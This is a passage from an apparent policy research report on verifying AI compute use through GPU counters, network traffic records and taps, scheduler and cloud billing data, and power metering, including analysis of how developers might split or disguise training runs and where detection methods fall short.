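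The mode also removes most of the readings covered so far. When confidential computing is fully on, NVIDIA disables all performance counters, which removes activity readings and instruction counts. It does this because an attacker could use the counters as a side channel, a way to work out secrets from the chip's physical behaviour. NVIDIA's statement covers only performance counters, so it is unclear from that statement whether power, temperature and memory use remain available. The mode also affects debugging tools, and NVIDIA warns that firewalls block Nsight Systems, its timeline tool.

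NVIDIA provides a third setting, CC-DevTools, which lets developers measure performance by turning off the security protections. The chip's attestation shows when this setting is active. It is unclear how much developers can measure with it, because NVIDIA's *Known Issues* list for Nsight Compute rules out profiling in any confidential-computing mode.

In confidential mode, a current chip can prove to a verifier which device it is and what firmware it runs, but it does not report how much arithmetic it did. The chip provides those readings outside confidential mode, but they are not protected from the machine's owner. A cloud provider that checks its tenants has the same problem, because a tenant who uses confidential mode for legitimate privacy reasons also turns off the provider's best evidence.

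### Proposals for a trusted operation meter

Ansari compares three designs for a meter that would count operations and resist interference from the chip's owner.

The cheapest option would be to adapt existing counters. RAND, a US research organisation, lists what an H100 can already track, including floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over both NVLink and PCIe. These counts are still weak evidence because an owner can reach them through the firmware, and they don't accumulate into a lifetime total. O'Gara and colleagues list secure meters and monotonic counters as components of hardware-enabled mechanisms. A monotonic counter can only go up, so restarting the machine wouldn't erase the record, whereas reloading the driver now erases the energy total.

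A second proposal, by James Petrie, would spread small security circuits across the chip. Each would hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of circuits, but the circuits would be exposed, with no single protective casing around them.

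FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) would instead put one extra processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out, and could keep a running total of operations without counting any twice. Because it would read the instructions, it should avoid the activity method's largest source of error, which is having to infer the number format. A single enclosure is easier to protect but is also a single point of failure. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

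Ansari suggests combining the approaches, with adapted counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate and guarantee processors where the verifier needs more assurance. None of the three approaches has a working prototype. The closest engineering work is *ShadowScope* (2025), a design for detecting tampering with GPU programs. It adds a small monitoring unit with eight 32-bit counters to each compute core, and a validator that compares the readings from each kernel with a stored record of how the kernel should behave. The researchers wrote the key circuits in a hardware description language to estimate their size, and found that the design had a minimal effect on speed, mostly from moving samples around the chip. These results come from simulation, and the hardware estimate is modelled on the GTX 480, a gaming card from 2010. Even so, they suggest that counting would add little overhead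 and that protecting the count is the hard part of building a trusted meter.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test that does not need a trusted counter. The verifier gives the GPU a matrix multiplication with a known number of operations and measures how long the answer takes. A chip that is busy with something else should take longer, so the test gives a rough estimate of how much of its capacity was free at that moment. It does not show what the chip was doing with the rest.

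## What the network records: which chips worked together

A chip's counters record how busy it was, but not which other chips shared the work. To find out which chips worked together, a verifier needs measurements from the connections between them. These range from byte counts to complete copies of the traffic.

### Counters, flow records and taps

The simplest measurement is a running count of the bytes that cross one link. NVIDIA's tools report this count for a GPU's NVLink and PCIe connections, each server's network card counts the bytes it sends and receives, and a switch counts the bytes through each port. These counters record how much data moved but not where it went, so 100 gigabytes that left a server may have gone to one machine or to fifty.

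The more often software reads a network counter, the more precisely it can time the traffic. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) used a program that read each server's network counters every 15 seconds during training. The traffic came in short bursts at close to the link's full speed, but averaging made it appear in their charts as a flat line at about 2 gigabytes a second.

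A flow record describes one transfer between two addresses. According to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), it typically includes the transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination, and the switches it passed through. Cloud providers get this data by setting their switches to copy part of each packet to a separate server, which barely affects the running job and needs no access to the customer's software.

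A network tap copies the traffic, including its contents. On optical fibre, the simplest tap is a splitter that diverts perhaps 5 or 10% of the light to a second receiver. Copper cables don't allow this, so a tap on copper has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, 2026).

| Reading | Endpoints | Volume | Timing | Content |
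|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte counter on a link | The two ends of that link only | Yes | As fine as the sampling | No |
| Switch port counter | Whatever is plugged into the port | Yes | As fine as the sampling | No |
| Flow record | Source and destination | Yes | Start and duration of each transfer | No |
| Tap | Source and destination | Yes | Down to billionths of a second | Yes, unless encrypted |

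Encryption mainly affects the last column. Switches need a packet's addresses to deliver it, so the endpoints, volume and timing normally stay readable even when the contents are encrypted. The provider can therefore still count bytes at the switch when a customer turns on confidential computing, which disables NVIDIA's performance counters.

Whether a verifier can recover the contents depends on who holds the keys. If the operator holds them, it can store them and decrypt the captured traffic later. In confidential computing, the keys may exist only inside protected hardware, in which case neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them after the session ends. Cankaya's research note describes this as an exception for now, because most frontier AI computation runs on unencrypted internal networks, though NVIDIA is moving towards encrypting more of its links.

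### Attached to the network, or part of the run

The software that manages a network must identify the devices attached to it. On an InfiniBand network, for example, a program called the subnet manager finds every connected device and gives it an address. The resulting list is a measurement, because compiling it requires no assumptions about what the devices are doing.

But the list doesn't show which chips share a job. Training jobs in commercial clouds normally share a network and compete for it, with each job occupying one or more servers (*MonkeyTree*, 2026). Jiang and colleagues found 19 separate training jobs on one cluster of 2,880 GPUs.

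Cluster membership therefore has to be inferred from which chips exchange data with each other, how much they exchange and with what timing. This is possible because developers divide training between chips in a few standard ways, each of which produces its own kind of traffic.

In data parallelism, many copies of the model combine their gradients at the end of each step. These transfers are very large, and the network software usually breaks them into flows of various sizes. In pipeline parallelism, several chips each hold some of a copy's layers. Each chip sends its results to the next during the forward pass and receives gradients back during the backward pass. These transfers are smaller, occur many times in each step and are nearly always the same size. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips, so the chips must exchange partial results inside every layer.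 Developers usually keep that traffic on the fast links within one server, so the switches between servers don't carry it.

Large runs combine these methods, so the number of GPUs they use follows a recognisable pattern. A copy of the model with eight pipeline stages, each divided between four chips, needs 32 GPUs, so the run can grow only in multiples of 32, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

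### How much data a training step moves

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, and so 140 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients per copy. One common way to combine them is a ring all-reduce. The copies form a ring and cut their gradients into as many pieces as there are copies. Each copy passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on, until every piece has collected a contribution from every copy. The finished sums then travel around the ring so that all the copies have them. With N copies and D bytes of gradients, each copy sends

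2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × D

With 16 copies of the model, each copy sends about 263 gigabytes per step, and this approaches 280 gigabytes as the number of copies grows. If a copy spans 64 chips, each chip handles one sixty-fourth of the gradients and sends up to about 4.4 gigabytes per step. An H100 server has 50 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per chip to other servers, so the exchange takes roughly a tenth of a second.

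The volume also gives a rough estimate of the model's size, but that estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The same 280 gigabytes could also come from a model half as large that sends its gradients as 32-bit numbers. If the switches add up the gradients, each chip sends its share only once, which halves the total.

Serving text to users takes far less traffic than training. Cankaya's research note estimates the traffic for a unit of 256 GPUs, using throughput figures that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published for its own servers. The unit would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes with its formatting data, so the unit would send 96 megabytes a second, or about 0.4 megabytes per chip. The chips in the training example send over 10,000 times as much if they complete one step a second.

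Sarbakysh and Moskvin make a similar comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Training it produces about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step. A 72-GPU serving unit that handles 10,000 tokens per GPU each second needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, at two bytes per token. They put the gap between training and serving traffic at around five orders of magnitude.

But the gap disappears if the verifier measures traffic between chips that serve one copy of a model together. Suppose an operator serves Llama 3 70B with tensor parallelism across eight chips. The model represents each token as 8,192 numbers and has 80 layers, and the chips need to combine those numbers twice per layer. With a ring all-reduce, every chip sends about 4.6 megabytes for each token the model processes, or about 4.6 gigabytes a second at 1,000 tokens a second.

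| Work | Data sent per chip each second | Where it travels |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model, 64 chips per copy, one step a second | 4.4 gigabytes | Between copies |
| Sending generated text to users from 256 GPUs | 0.4 megabytes | Out of the unit |
| Serving a 70-billion-parameter model split across eight chips, 1,000 tokens a second | 4.6 gigabytes | Within one server |

A counter on an NVLink connection could therefore show the same volume of data for training and for serving. But chips training different copies of a model have to exchange data at every step, while chips serving different copies don't need to.

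This only helps if the verifier draws the boundary around a whole copy, and a copy may not fit in one server. DeepSeek spread each of its token-generating copies over 18 servers and each prompt-processing group over four. Separating the two phases also adds traffic, because each conversation's key-value cache has to move from the prompt-processing group to the token-generating one. Serving Llama 3 70B at ten 4,000-token prompts a second would move about 13 gigabytes a second this way. A verifier that limited traffic between servers without allowing for these arrangements would flag ordinary serving as training.

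Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the distinction on two servers with two A100s each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, and serving text sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to their alarm threshold of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the threshold, so they suggest allowing for occasional bursts. The results support the basic claim, but the main text-serving test ran its 70-billion-parameter model on a single server, so it shows little about the harder case, where one copy of a model spans many servers.

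### Reconstructing jobs from flow records

Jiang and colleagues have gone furthest in inferring cluster membership on real machines. Their system, LLMPrism, diagnoses slow jobs on a commercial training platform that serves hundreds of internal users and partner companies, and has run there since October 2024. The platform's engineers know which machines a customer rents, but not how many jobs the customer runs on them or which machines each job uses, so LLMPrism infers both from flow records.

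LLMPrism starts with each GPU in its own group and merges two groups whenever a flow connects them, which produces clusters of GPUs that communicate across servers. One job may still appear as several clusters, because its tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the servers and never reaches a network switch. For example, the first GPU in each server might exchange gradients only with the first GPUs in the other servers, and the second only with the other second GPUs. LLMPrism therefore merges clusters that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

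Next, LLMPrism infers what each pair of GPUs was doing. Gaps between flows are much shorter within a training step than between steps, so a statistical test for sudden changes in the gaps can find where each step begins. If all the flows between two GPUs in a step are the same size, LLMPrism labels the pair as pipeline traffic, and otherwise as data-parallel traffic. It then corrects some of its mistakes using the rule that if GPU A shares gradients with GPU B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.

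One minute of flow records was enough to identify the 19 jobs on the 2,880-GPU cluster, and the researchers confirmed the result with the teams that ran them. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, where the researchers knew how the work was divided, the labels were 96% accurate after one minute without the correction rule and 100% accurate with it. For another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline of steps differed from the training program's own logs by no more than 0.3%.

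These are strong results for cooperative customers. The researchers could not check outside tenants' jobs at scale because of customer privacy, so they tested only internal teams' jobs, and nobody was trying to hide a run. The method also assumes that GPUs that communicate belong to the same training job. The merging rule would treat two jobs as one if each used half of the GPUs in the same servers. A job that fits in one server would produce no network flows.

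Network monitoring misses more as machines get larger. In a rack of 72 GPUs on shared NVLink switches, a job can use all 72 without sending gradients over the ordinary network. Google's largest TPU pods connect around 9,000 chips. According to Cankaya's research note, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending traffic through a tap on the links between pods.

### Taps that commit the operator to a record

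A verifier that doesn't trust the operator's counters or flow records could install its own taps. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival states to do this without exposing the operator's secrets.

The operator first groups its chips into units whose only connection to the outside runs through a tap. Guards and inspectors make sure there is no other cable. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes, and sends the verifier only those. The operator can also read the fibre that carries the hashes, so it can recalculate them and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.

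The operator keeps the original data and can add a list that labels each stretch of hashes, for example as a reply to a user or a file download. The labels are declared quantities, but the operator can't change the data afterwards without breaking the match with the hashes. Later, the verifier picks samples at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed computing environment on the operator's premises. Software there checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether the declared work explains the traffic.

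A unit's physical boundary largely determines which chips could have worked together. If a unit contains 256 chips and its only outside connection is a slow, tapped link, those chips can't have taken part in a normal training run with thousands of others. This conclusion is firmer than one drawn from flow records because it doesn't depend on recognising a pattern.

The boundary suits serving better than training. A serving unit can be a few hundred chips, with all the heavy traffic inside it. A training run needs either a boundary as large as the run or extra taps on the links that carry gradients and checkpoints. The working paper leaves those internal links untapped by default because they are much faster, delays on them slow the work, and a block of gradients is hard to interpret without knowing its job, layer and step.

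Cankaya's research note suggests sampling the traffic between groups of chips because there is far too much to record in full. The links from one 256-GPU unit to the others could carry up to about 205 trillion bits a second. The verifier could put a splitter on every link and have a selector connect one link at a time, at random, to a recording device. Capturing 0.01% of the traffic would mean about 20 billion bits a second, which one device could process. The operator couldn't predict which transfer the verifier would capture, and a block of gradients is distinctive enough to compare with the declared run. The splitters would miss traffic that stays on copper inside a rack, which a verifier probably couldn't tap without help from the chip or switch makers.

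The research note estimates that the materials for taps at the edge of a data centre would cost under 0.01% of the facility's cost, and that the materials for sampling the links between accelerators would cost 0.2 to 1.5%. Neither figure includes guards or inspections. The edge estimate assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the traffic from serving users, but no published measurements confirm this.

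Several parts remain unbuilt or untested. A splitter weakens the signal on a live link, and it is unclear whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss. Packet headers and timing can carry hidden messages, so the system needs a device that rewrites them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify such a device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device is only a design so far, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration model within a few months. They also note that a tap at the edge makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but doesn't directly stop the work itself. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 GPUs.

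### Runs that communicate rarely

Inferring from traffic which chips worked together relies on copies of the model exchanging gradients at every step. Some training methods exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, the best known, each group of chips trains its own copy for many steps and only occasionally averages its changes with those of the other groups.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their alarm on a DiLoCo training run in which two servers synchronised every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off, because each synchronisation caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above the threshold. An operator could try to fit bursts between the 15-second readings, but a second alarm, triggered by 2 gigabytes of traffic in an hour, would catch that.

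Detecting that training is happening is easier than working out which chips took part. If each step takes a second, groups of chips that synchronise every 500 steps communicate about once every eight minutes. A method that examines one minute of flow records would usually find no traffic between the groups and report each as a separate job. The verifier could fix this by examining hours of records, but these would include more unrelated contacts between machines, any of which could make the method mistake two jobs for one. The published accuracy figures for flow records come from windows of one to ten minutes on ordinary training, so they don't show how well longer windows would work for groups that synchronise this rarely.

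If such a run is spread over several sites, a volume counter at a site's edge probably wouldn't reveal it either. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a site that takes part in a ring with the others would send about 280 gigabytes every 500 steps, an average of 4.5 billion bits a second. That rate would stand out immediately in a test on two small servers. But Cankaya's research note estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs sends roughly 600 billion bits a second when it serves text at full capacity, and the synchronisation would add less than 1% to that.

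Flow records at the edge would do better, because they would show large, regular transfers between the same few sites, whereas text goes to many different users. But the verifier would need records from every site to reconstruct the run, and the operator could route the transfers through an intermediary. A backup of company data between two sites would also produce large, regular transfers, so the verifier would have to examine their contents or ask the operator to explain them.

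Reinforcement learning is harder still, because much of the run really is inference. The machines that generate answers and the machines that update the model can work loosely together, with generated text going one way and new parameters occasionally going the other. The text is tiny, and although the parameters are large, at 140 gigabytes per copy of the example model, they travel in only one direction. A byte counter can't distinguish these updates from loading a model to serve users, so an exception for model loading, which serving needs, could also cover them.

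Frequent reloading of the model might reveal a reinforcement learning run, since a machine that serves users has little reason to reload the model every few minutes. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, and they warn that their method may fail on it. They say the same of LoRA, a form of training that changes only a small fraction of the parameters and so has much less to synchronise.

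The generating machines could also exchange data with the training machines only through shared storage, writing their answers there and fetching new parameters from it. Records of flows between GPUs would then show no contact between the two groups. Records that included storage would link them, but would also link them to every other job that used the same storage. Reinforcement learning can involve far more generation than training, so a verifier who identified only the training machines could miss most of the run's computation.

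## What schedulers and cloud providers record about jobs

A scheduler assigns chips to jobs, so its records list the machines each job held and the time it held them. A verifier with only flow records has to reconstruct this information. Cloud providers keep a coarser version of it because they charge by the machine and the hour.

### Reading a job record

Slurm is a scheduler common on research clusters, including Perlmutter. It keeps a record of every job, and the manual page SchedMD's *sacct* lists more than 100 fields that a record can contain. This invented record has the ones that matter most to a verifier:

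| Field | Example | Kind | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and account | jlee, climate | Declared | Someone set up the login and chose the account's name |
| GPUs requested | 1,020 | Declared | The user asked for them |
| GPUs allocated | 1,024 | Measured | Slurm counted what it handed over |
| Machines | gpu[001-128] | Measured | Slurm chose them |
| Start and end | 3 March 08:00, 17 March 08:00 | Measured | Slurm's clock |
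| Job name | weather-ensemble | Declared | The user typed it |
| Comment | seasonal forecast | Declared | Someone typed it, and can edit it later |
| Exit code | 0 | Declared | The program usually sets it |
| State | COMPLETED | Partly declared | Slurm saw the job end, but "completed" means only that the exit code was zero |

The user requested 1,020 GPUs and received 1,024 because this cluster allocates whole machines of eight GPUs. The job held them for 14 days, or 336 hours, for a total of 344,064 GPU-hours. This total can be calculated from the recorded fields without any assumption about the workload. The record has no field for operations, so estimating them requires an assumption about how busy the chips were.

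Slurm's CPU-time field is easy to misread. SchedMD describes it as "time used", but Slurm calculates it by multiplying elapsed time by the number of processors, so an idle processor counts as much as a busy one. Slurm doesn't track GPUs until an administrator adds them to a list of resources, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*. Otherwise, a verifier has to take the list of machines and look up how many GPUs each one has.

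If a machine fails, Slurm can return the job to the queue and run it again under the same job number, and a default query then shows only the latest attempt. If the sample job had failed after five days and then run for nine more, the query would show 221,184 GPU-hours, 36% below the real total. The database keeps the first attempt, and a verifier can retrieve both by requesting duplicate records. Slurm gives each attempt its own identifier and assigns a new one when a job grows or shrinks, so a full set of records can show which machines took part at which times.

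### Labels

The sample job's name is a declared value, so it doesn't prove that the job simulated the weather. Slurm's workload characterization key is an arbitrary string for grouping accounts, not a classification of the workload.

When software assigns a label, it is harder to see that the label still depends on what the user declared. NVIDIA Run:ai, a platform for managing AI work on shared clusters, categorises workloads as build, train or deploy. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* explains that the category depends on the workload's type, such as a notebook, a PyTorch job, an inference service or a virtual machine. The type reflects how the user submitted the program and doesn't show what the program does. A virtual machine, for example, can run anything but still gets a default category.

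Administrators can also change a type's category with a few requests to the platform. If an administrator moved PyTorch jobs from one category to another, the dashboard would label them differently even though the chips were doing the same work. A verifier who received only a chart of GPU-hours by category could not detect the change.

A label is still useful because it can be checked. If a job is labeled "inference" but its machines exchange gigabytes every second across the whole job, the operator would need to explain the mismatch.

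### Requested, allocated and used

Cankur and colleagues found large gaps between allocation and use on the Perlmutter supercomputer. Some of its A100 chips have 40 gigabytes of memory and others have 80. In the month they studied, 2,947 jobs specifically requested the larger kind. In 55% of those jobs, memory use peaked at half the chip's capacity or less, so they should have fitted on the smaller chip. Only 20% of the jobs ever used 80% or more of the capacity. The readings came every ten seconds and could have missed short spikes, but probably not in half the jobs.

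The number of GPUs can mislead in the same way. Perlmutter allocates whole machines of four GPUs even to users who ask for one, and in 12% of the four-GPU jobs, three of the GPUs never ran anything. Each hour of such a job is recorded as four GPU-hours but includes at most one GPU-hour of work. Among jobs with 512 GPUs or more, median GPU utilization was about 20%, and this measure tends to overstate how much work a GPU is doing. The researchers suggest that these jobs spent much of their time communicating and waiting.

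A company that pays for thousands of chips to train one model has strong reasons to keep them busy, so the gap between the chip-hours it holds and the chip-hours it uses is probably much smaller than Perlmutter's. In either case, the chip-hours a job held are an upper limit on the chip-hours it used.

Slurm can also record GPU memory and GPU utilization when an administrator turns on GPU tracking, according to SchedMD. In *Usage gathering for GPUs*, a mailing-list exchange (Samuel and Vecerka, 2023), Samuel reported about half a gigabyte of GPU memory and a utilization of 76 for a test program on Perlmutter. Vecerka had turned on the tracking but hadn't managed to collect either value. Even when the collection works, it provides basic telemetry and no count of operations.

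### What a provider can see of a tenant

A tenant that rents whole machines usually runs its own scheduler on them, so the tenant has the job records and the provider has only a record of the rental. If a company rents 128 machines for three months and runs forty jobs on them, the provider's bill shows the number of machines and the rental period but not the jobs.

AWS's *Line item details* describes the columns in the usage reports that Amazon's cloud service gives its customers. A line for a rented machine contains the customer's account number, the type of machine, the start and end of the period it covers, and the amount of usage. It shows the individual machine's identifier only if the customer chose to include it. That column is blank on lines for data transfer, so the bill doesn't link traffic to a machine. The "operation" column records the type of request, such as RunInstances, which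 starts a machine, and not arithmetic operations. A total of chip-hours must exclude the lines for fees, taxes, credits and refunds.

The provider's internal records go further than the bill. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, surveyed what providers collect, using their privacy policies, public data and conversations with companies. The "kind" column below applies the terms measured and declared to their five categories:

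| Data | Examples | Kind | Does the provider collect it? | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details; time of access, IP address | Mostly declared; access times and IP addresses are measured | Yes | Fake much of it |
| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours | Measured | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Readings from the cluster | Power, traffic between machines | Measured | Yes | Change how the workload runs, probably at a cost in speed |
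| Readings from inside the machine | Core utilization, memory bandwidth | Measured | Some providers do | The same |
| The workload itself | Code, data, training settings | Not recorded | No | Not applicable |

Providers use these records to infer anything else they report about a tenant's work, such as whether it was training or how many operations it took.

The difference between the third and fourth rows matters most when a tenant rents a whole machine. To read a chip's counters, the provider needs privileged software on the machine, such as a hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines. If the tenant has full control of the machine, the provider may have no such software on it. The provider can still measure the machine's power use and see how much data it sends, when, and to which other machines.

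Providers normally look at customers' code or data only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that a provider ask its large customers to declare what they are running, check the declarations against the readings, and follow up on any mismatch. They interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect such readings to optimise their services. They also warn that a provider that gains from its customer's progress has an unusually strong incentive to join in false reporting. For example, Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic.

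Under Executive Order 14110, the US Department of Commerce proposed in early 2024 that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs, but the order is no longer in force. In April 2026, Ansari treated the order as a precedent and rated identity checks as near-term rather than deployable. A single provider could easily check identities, but a customer it turned away could divide its work among other providers.

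### One run across several jobs, accounts or providers

Long training runs often leave several job records for innocent reasons. Perlmutter limits jobs to 48 hours, so a two-week run there would take at least seven jobs, each later one resuming from the previous one's checkpoint. Adding up their compute is simple if the jobs share an account and the operator says which ones belong together.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers a developer who splits a training run to avoid a rule. The term "structuring" comes from banking, where customers break up a large transfer to keep each part below the reporting limit. The developer could run the segments one after another, with different accounts or providers, and pass the partly trained model along. It could also run them at the same time, with each segment training on its own share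 of the data and exchanging updates. Or it could disguise the training as inference, perhaps by adding fake internet traffic.

Their detection method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Those providers can record each workload's hardware, duration, network bandwidth and data traffic.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to each other or to a central body, under customer identifiers instead of names.
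- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, so a method that forces a run to take three years or more has done its job.

Seferis and Fist consider the second assumption largely true already. Current practice is furthest from meeting the fourth, and they think the main obstacle to it is political.

The method has two steps. In the first, the provider classifies each workload. If the customer declares it as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider compares three numbers with thresholds: the operations the hardware could have done, the rate at which it could have done them, and the bandwidth between machines. A workload above all three thresholds is "training", one above only some is "potentially training", and one below all three is "non-training". A customer can't avoid this check by falsely declaring inference.

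In the second step, someone with access to the reports adds up one customer's flagged workloads that ran one after another. They also add up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then check combinations of the two. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined rate reaches the rate threshold, the customer is due for inspection.

Seferis and Fist suggest setting the rate threshold so low that a frontier model would take three or four years to train below it. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations and three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,070 H100s at their 16-bit peak. The first step uses what the hardware could have done, so the rate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, and a customer with 1,100 H100s would face inspection even if it only ran a chatbot. With the EU's threshold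 of 10^25, the limit would be about 107 H100s, or 14 servers. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few customers to be large enough to trigger one and consider a missed training run worse. This trade-off is reasonable with a limit of 1,070 chips but much less so with 107, when many more customers could trigger false alarms.

They argue this without testing it on real or simulated workloads. They say disguising a workload fails because a developer can add fake activity but can't reduce the computation and bandwidth that training needs. Splitting a run into consecutive segments fails because the rate stays the same, and running segments in parallel fails because they have to exchange updates and the provider can see that exchange. The first two points are fairly convincing for any single large rental, since the provider knows how many chips it rented out.

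The weak point is that the second step adds up only the workloads that providers flagged in the first. Suppose a developer rents 20 separate groups of 1,000 H100s from several providers and replaces each rental after 11 days. Each rental stays below the rate threshold and below 10^24 operations, the total that Seferis and Fist suggest for the first step, so only the bandwidth test could flag it. Seferis and Fist would set the bandwidth threshold at the speed of the best GPU connectors. If this means NVLink, the threshold would be 450 gigabytes a second per chip, and an ordinary network between servers runs at only 50. Every rental would then count as non-training and the second step would have nothing to add up, although 20,000 H100s at peak speed could do 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A lower bandwidth threshold would flag these rentals, but also nearly every other modern AI cluster.

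The method also assesses each customer separately and does not compare data traffic between customers, so two front companies with the same owner would have separate totals. Linking them would depend on identity checks, and Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of the information they give. Since few customers need frontier-scale hardware, they suggest borrowing the deeper checks that banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning reports on a company's real owners.

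Seferis and Fist acknowledge that training could defeat the method if it needed almost no communication between segments. The low-communication experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut traffic about 500-fold, but on only four servers with eight GPUs each. They expect the method to still work at that reduction because they would set the data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of normal training.

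Training a model with 140 gigabytes of gradients for a million steps would normally generate about 140 petabytes of traffic per copy, so a threshold a thousand times lower would be 140 terabytes. Synchronising every 500 steps would exceed that threshold, at 280 terabytes, but synchronising every 5,000 steps would send only 28 terabytes. Seferis and Fist are unsure whether training with so little communication would work for frontier models. They say that if it did, verification might have to rely on attestation by the hardware.

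## What power draw says about the amount of computation

Every operation a chip executes uses some energy, and a meter on the supply cable can measure that energy without relying on the operator's software or logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten ways to check compliance with an AI treaty. It suggests that a verifier could convert the energy supplied to a data centre into a reasonable estimate of the operations done there. It also warns that coarse readings may reveal only large violations, and that the conversion needs more research. The conversion depends on where the meter sits and how much energy each operation took.

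### Where a meter can sit

The power reading taken closest to the chip comes from a sensor that NVIDIA builds into its cards. The sensor calculates power from the voltage across small resistors between the power connector and the chip. The reading covers the whole board, including memory and the circuits that lower the supply voltage to about one volt. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested this sensor on more than 70 GPUs against an external meter and found errors of about 5%, or roughly 30 watts on a 700-watt card. On the A100 and H100, the sensor samples power only a quarter of the time, so it can badly misread a load that changes quickly.

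An external meter does not depend on the operator's software, but it has to measure all of the current. Cards that plug into an expansion slot can draw up to 75 watts through the slot, which a clamp on the power cable would miss.

Meters further from the chip also record the power used by other equipment. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s at the rack's power distribution unit. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, 7.9 while training a language model and about 8.4 in a stress test, against a rated maximum of 10.2. Eight H100s can draw at most 5.6 kilowatts, so at least 2.3 of the 7.9 kilowatts drawn in training went to CPUs, main memory, network cards and fans.

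The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much each level adds at full load, using NVIDIA's designs for its GB200 systems:

| Where the meter sits | What the reading includes | Power relative to the GPUs alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPU card | Chip, its memory, voltage conversion on the card | 1 |
| Server or rack | Also processors, main memory, network cards, fans | 1.53 |
| All computing equipment | Also switches between servers, management machines | 1.74 |
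| Building | Also cooling, lighting, electrical losses | 2.44 |

GPUs account for about 41% of the power measured at the building's grid connection. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a building's electricity use to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4, the average of two sources that give 1.44 and 1.35. If a building draws 140 megawatts, the two sources' figures imply computing loads of about 97 and 104 megawatts, a difference large enough to run more than 5,000 H100s.

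A verifier could reduce that error by metering the computing equipment directly, but the meter would still measure energy, not computation. According to interface's *From Chips to Grids*, European monitoring tracks PUE and total electricity use, but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

### From energy to operations

Kimpson and colleagues, whose paper asks how much hidden computation a trusted meter could rule out, start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

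P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P₀ is the overhead, the power the machine draws whether or not it computes anything, such as the power lost to current leaking through idle transistors.

The meter measures only total power draw, P. Suppose a chip does 200 trillion operations a second at 1.5 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule) and has 80 watts of overhead. It draws 380 watts. A chip that does 150 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each, with the same overhead, also draws 380 watts. Both workloads produce the same power trace, so you can't tell from the trace alone which one ran.

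Power draw can be predicted fairly well from the operations a server performs if its operator cooperates. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) predicted the power draw of H100 servers this way with an average error of 11.4%, while estimates based on the servers' rated power were off by 27 to 37%. But they knew which models the servers were training, and a verifier has to infer the operations from the power draw without that knowledge.

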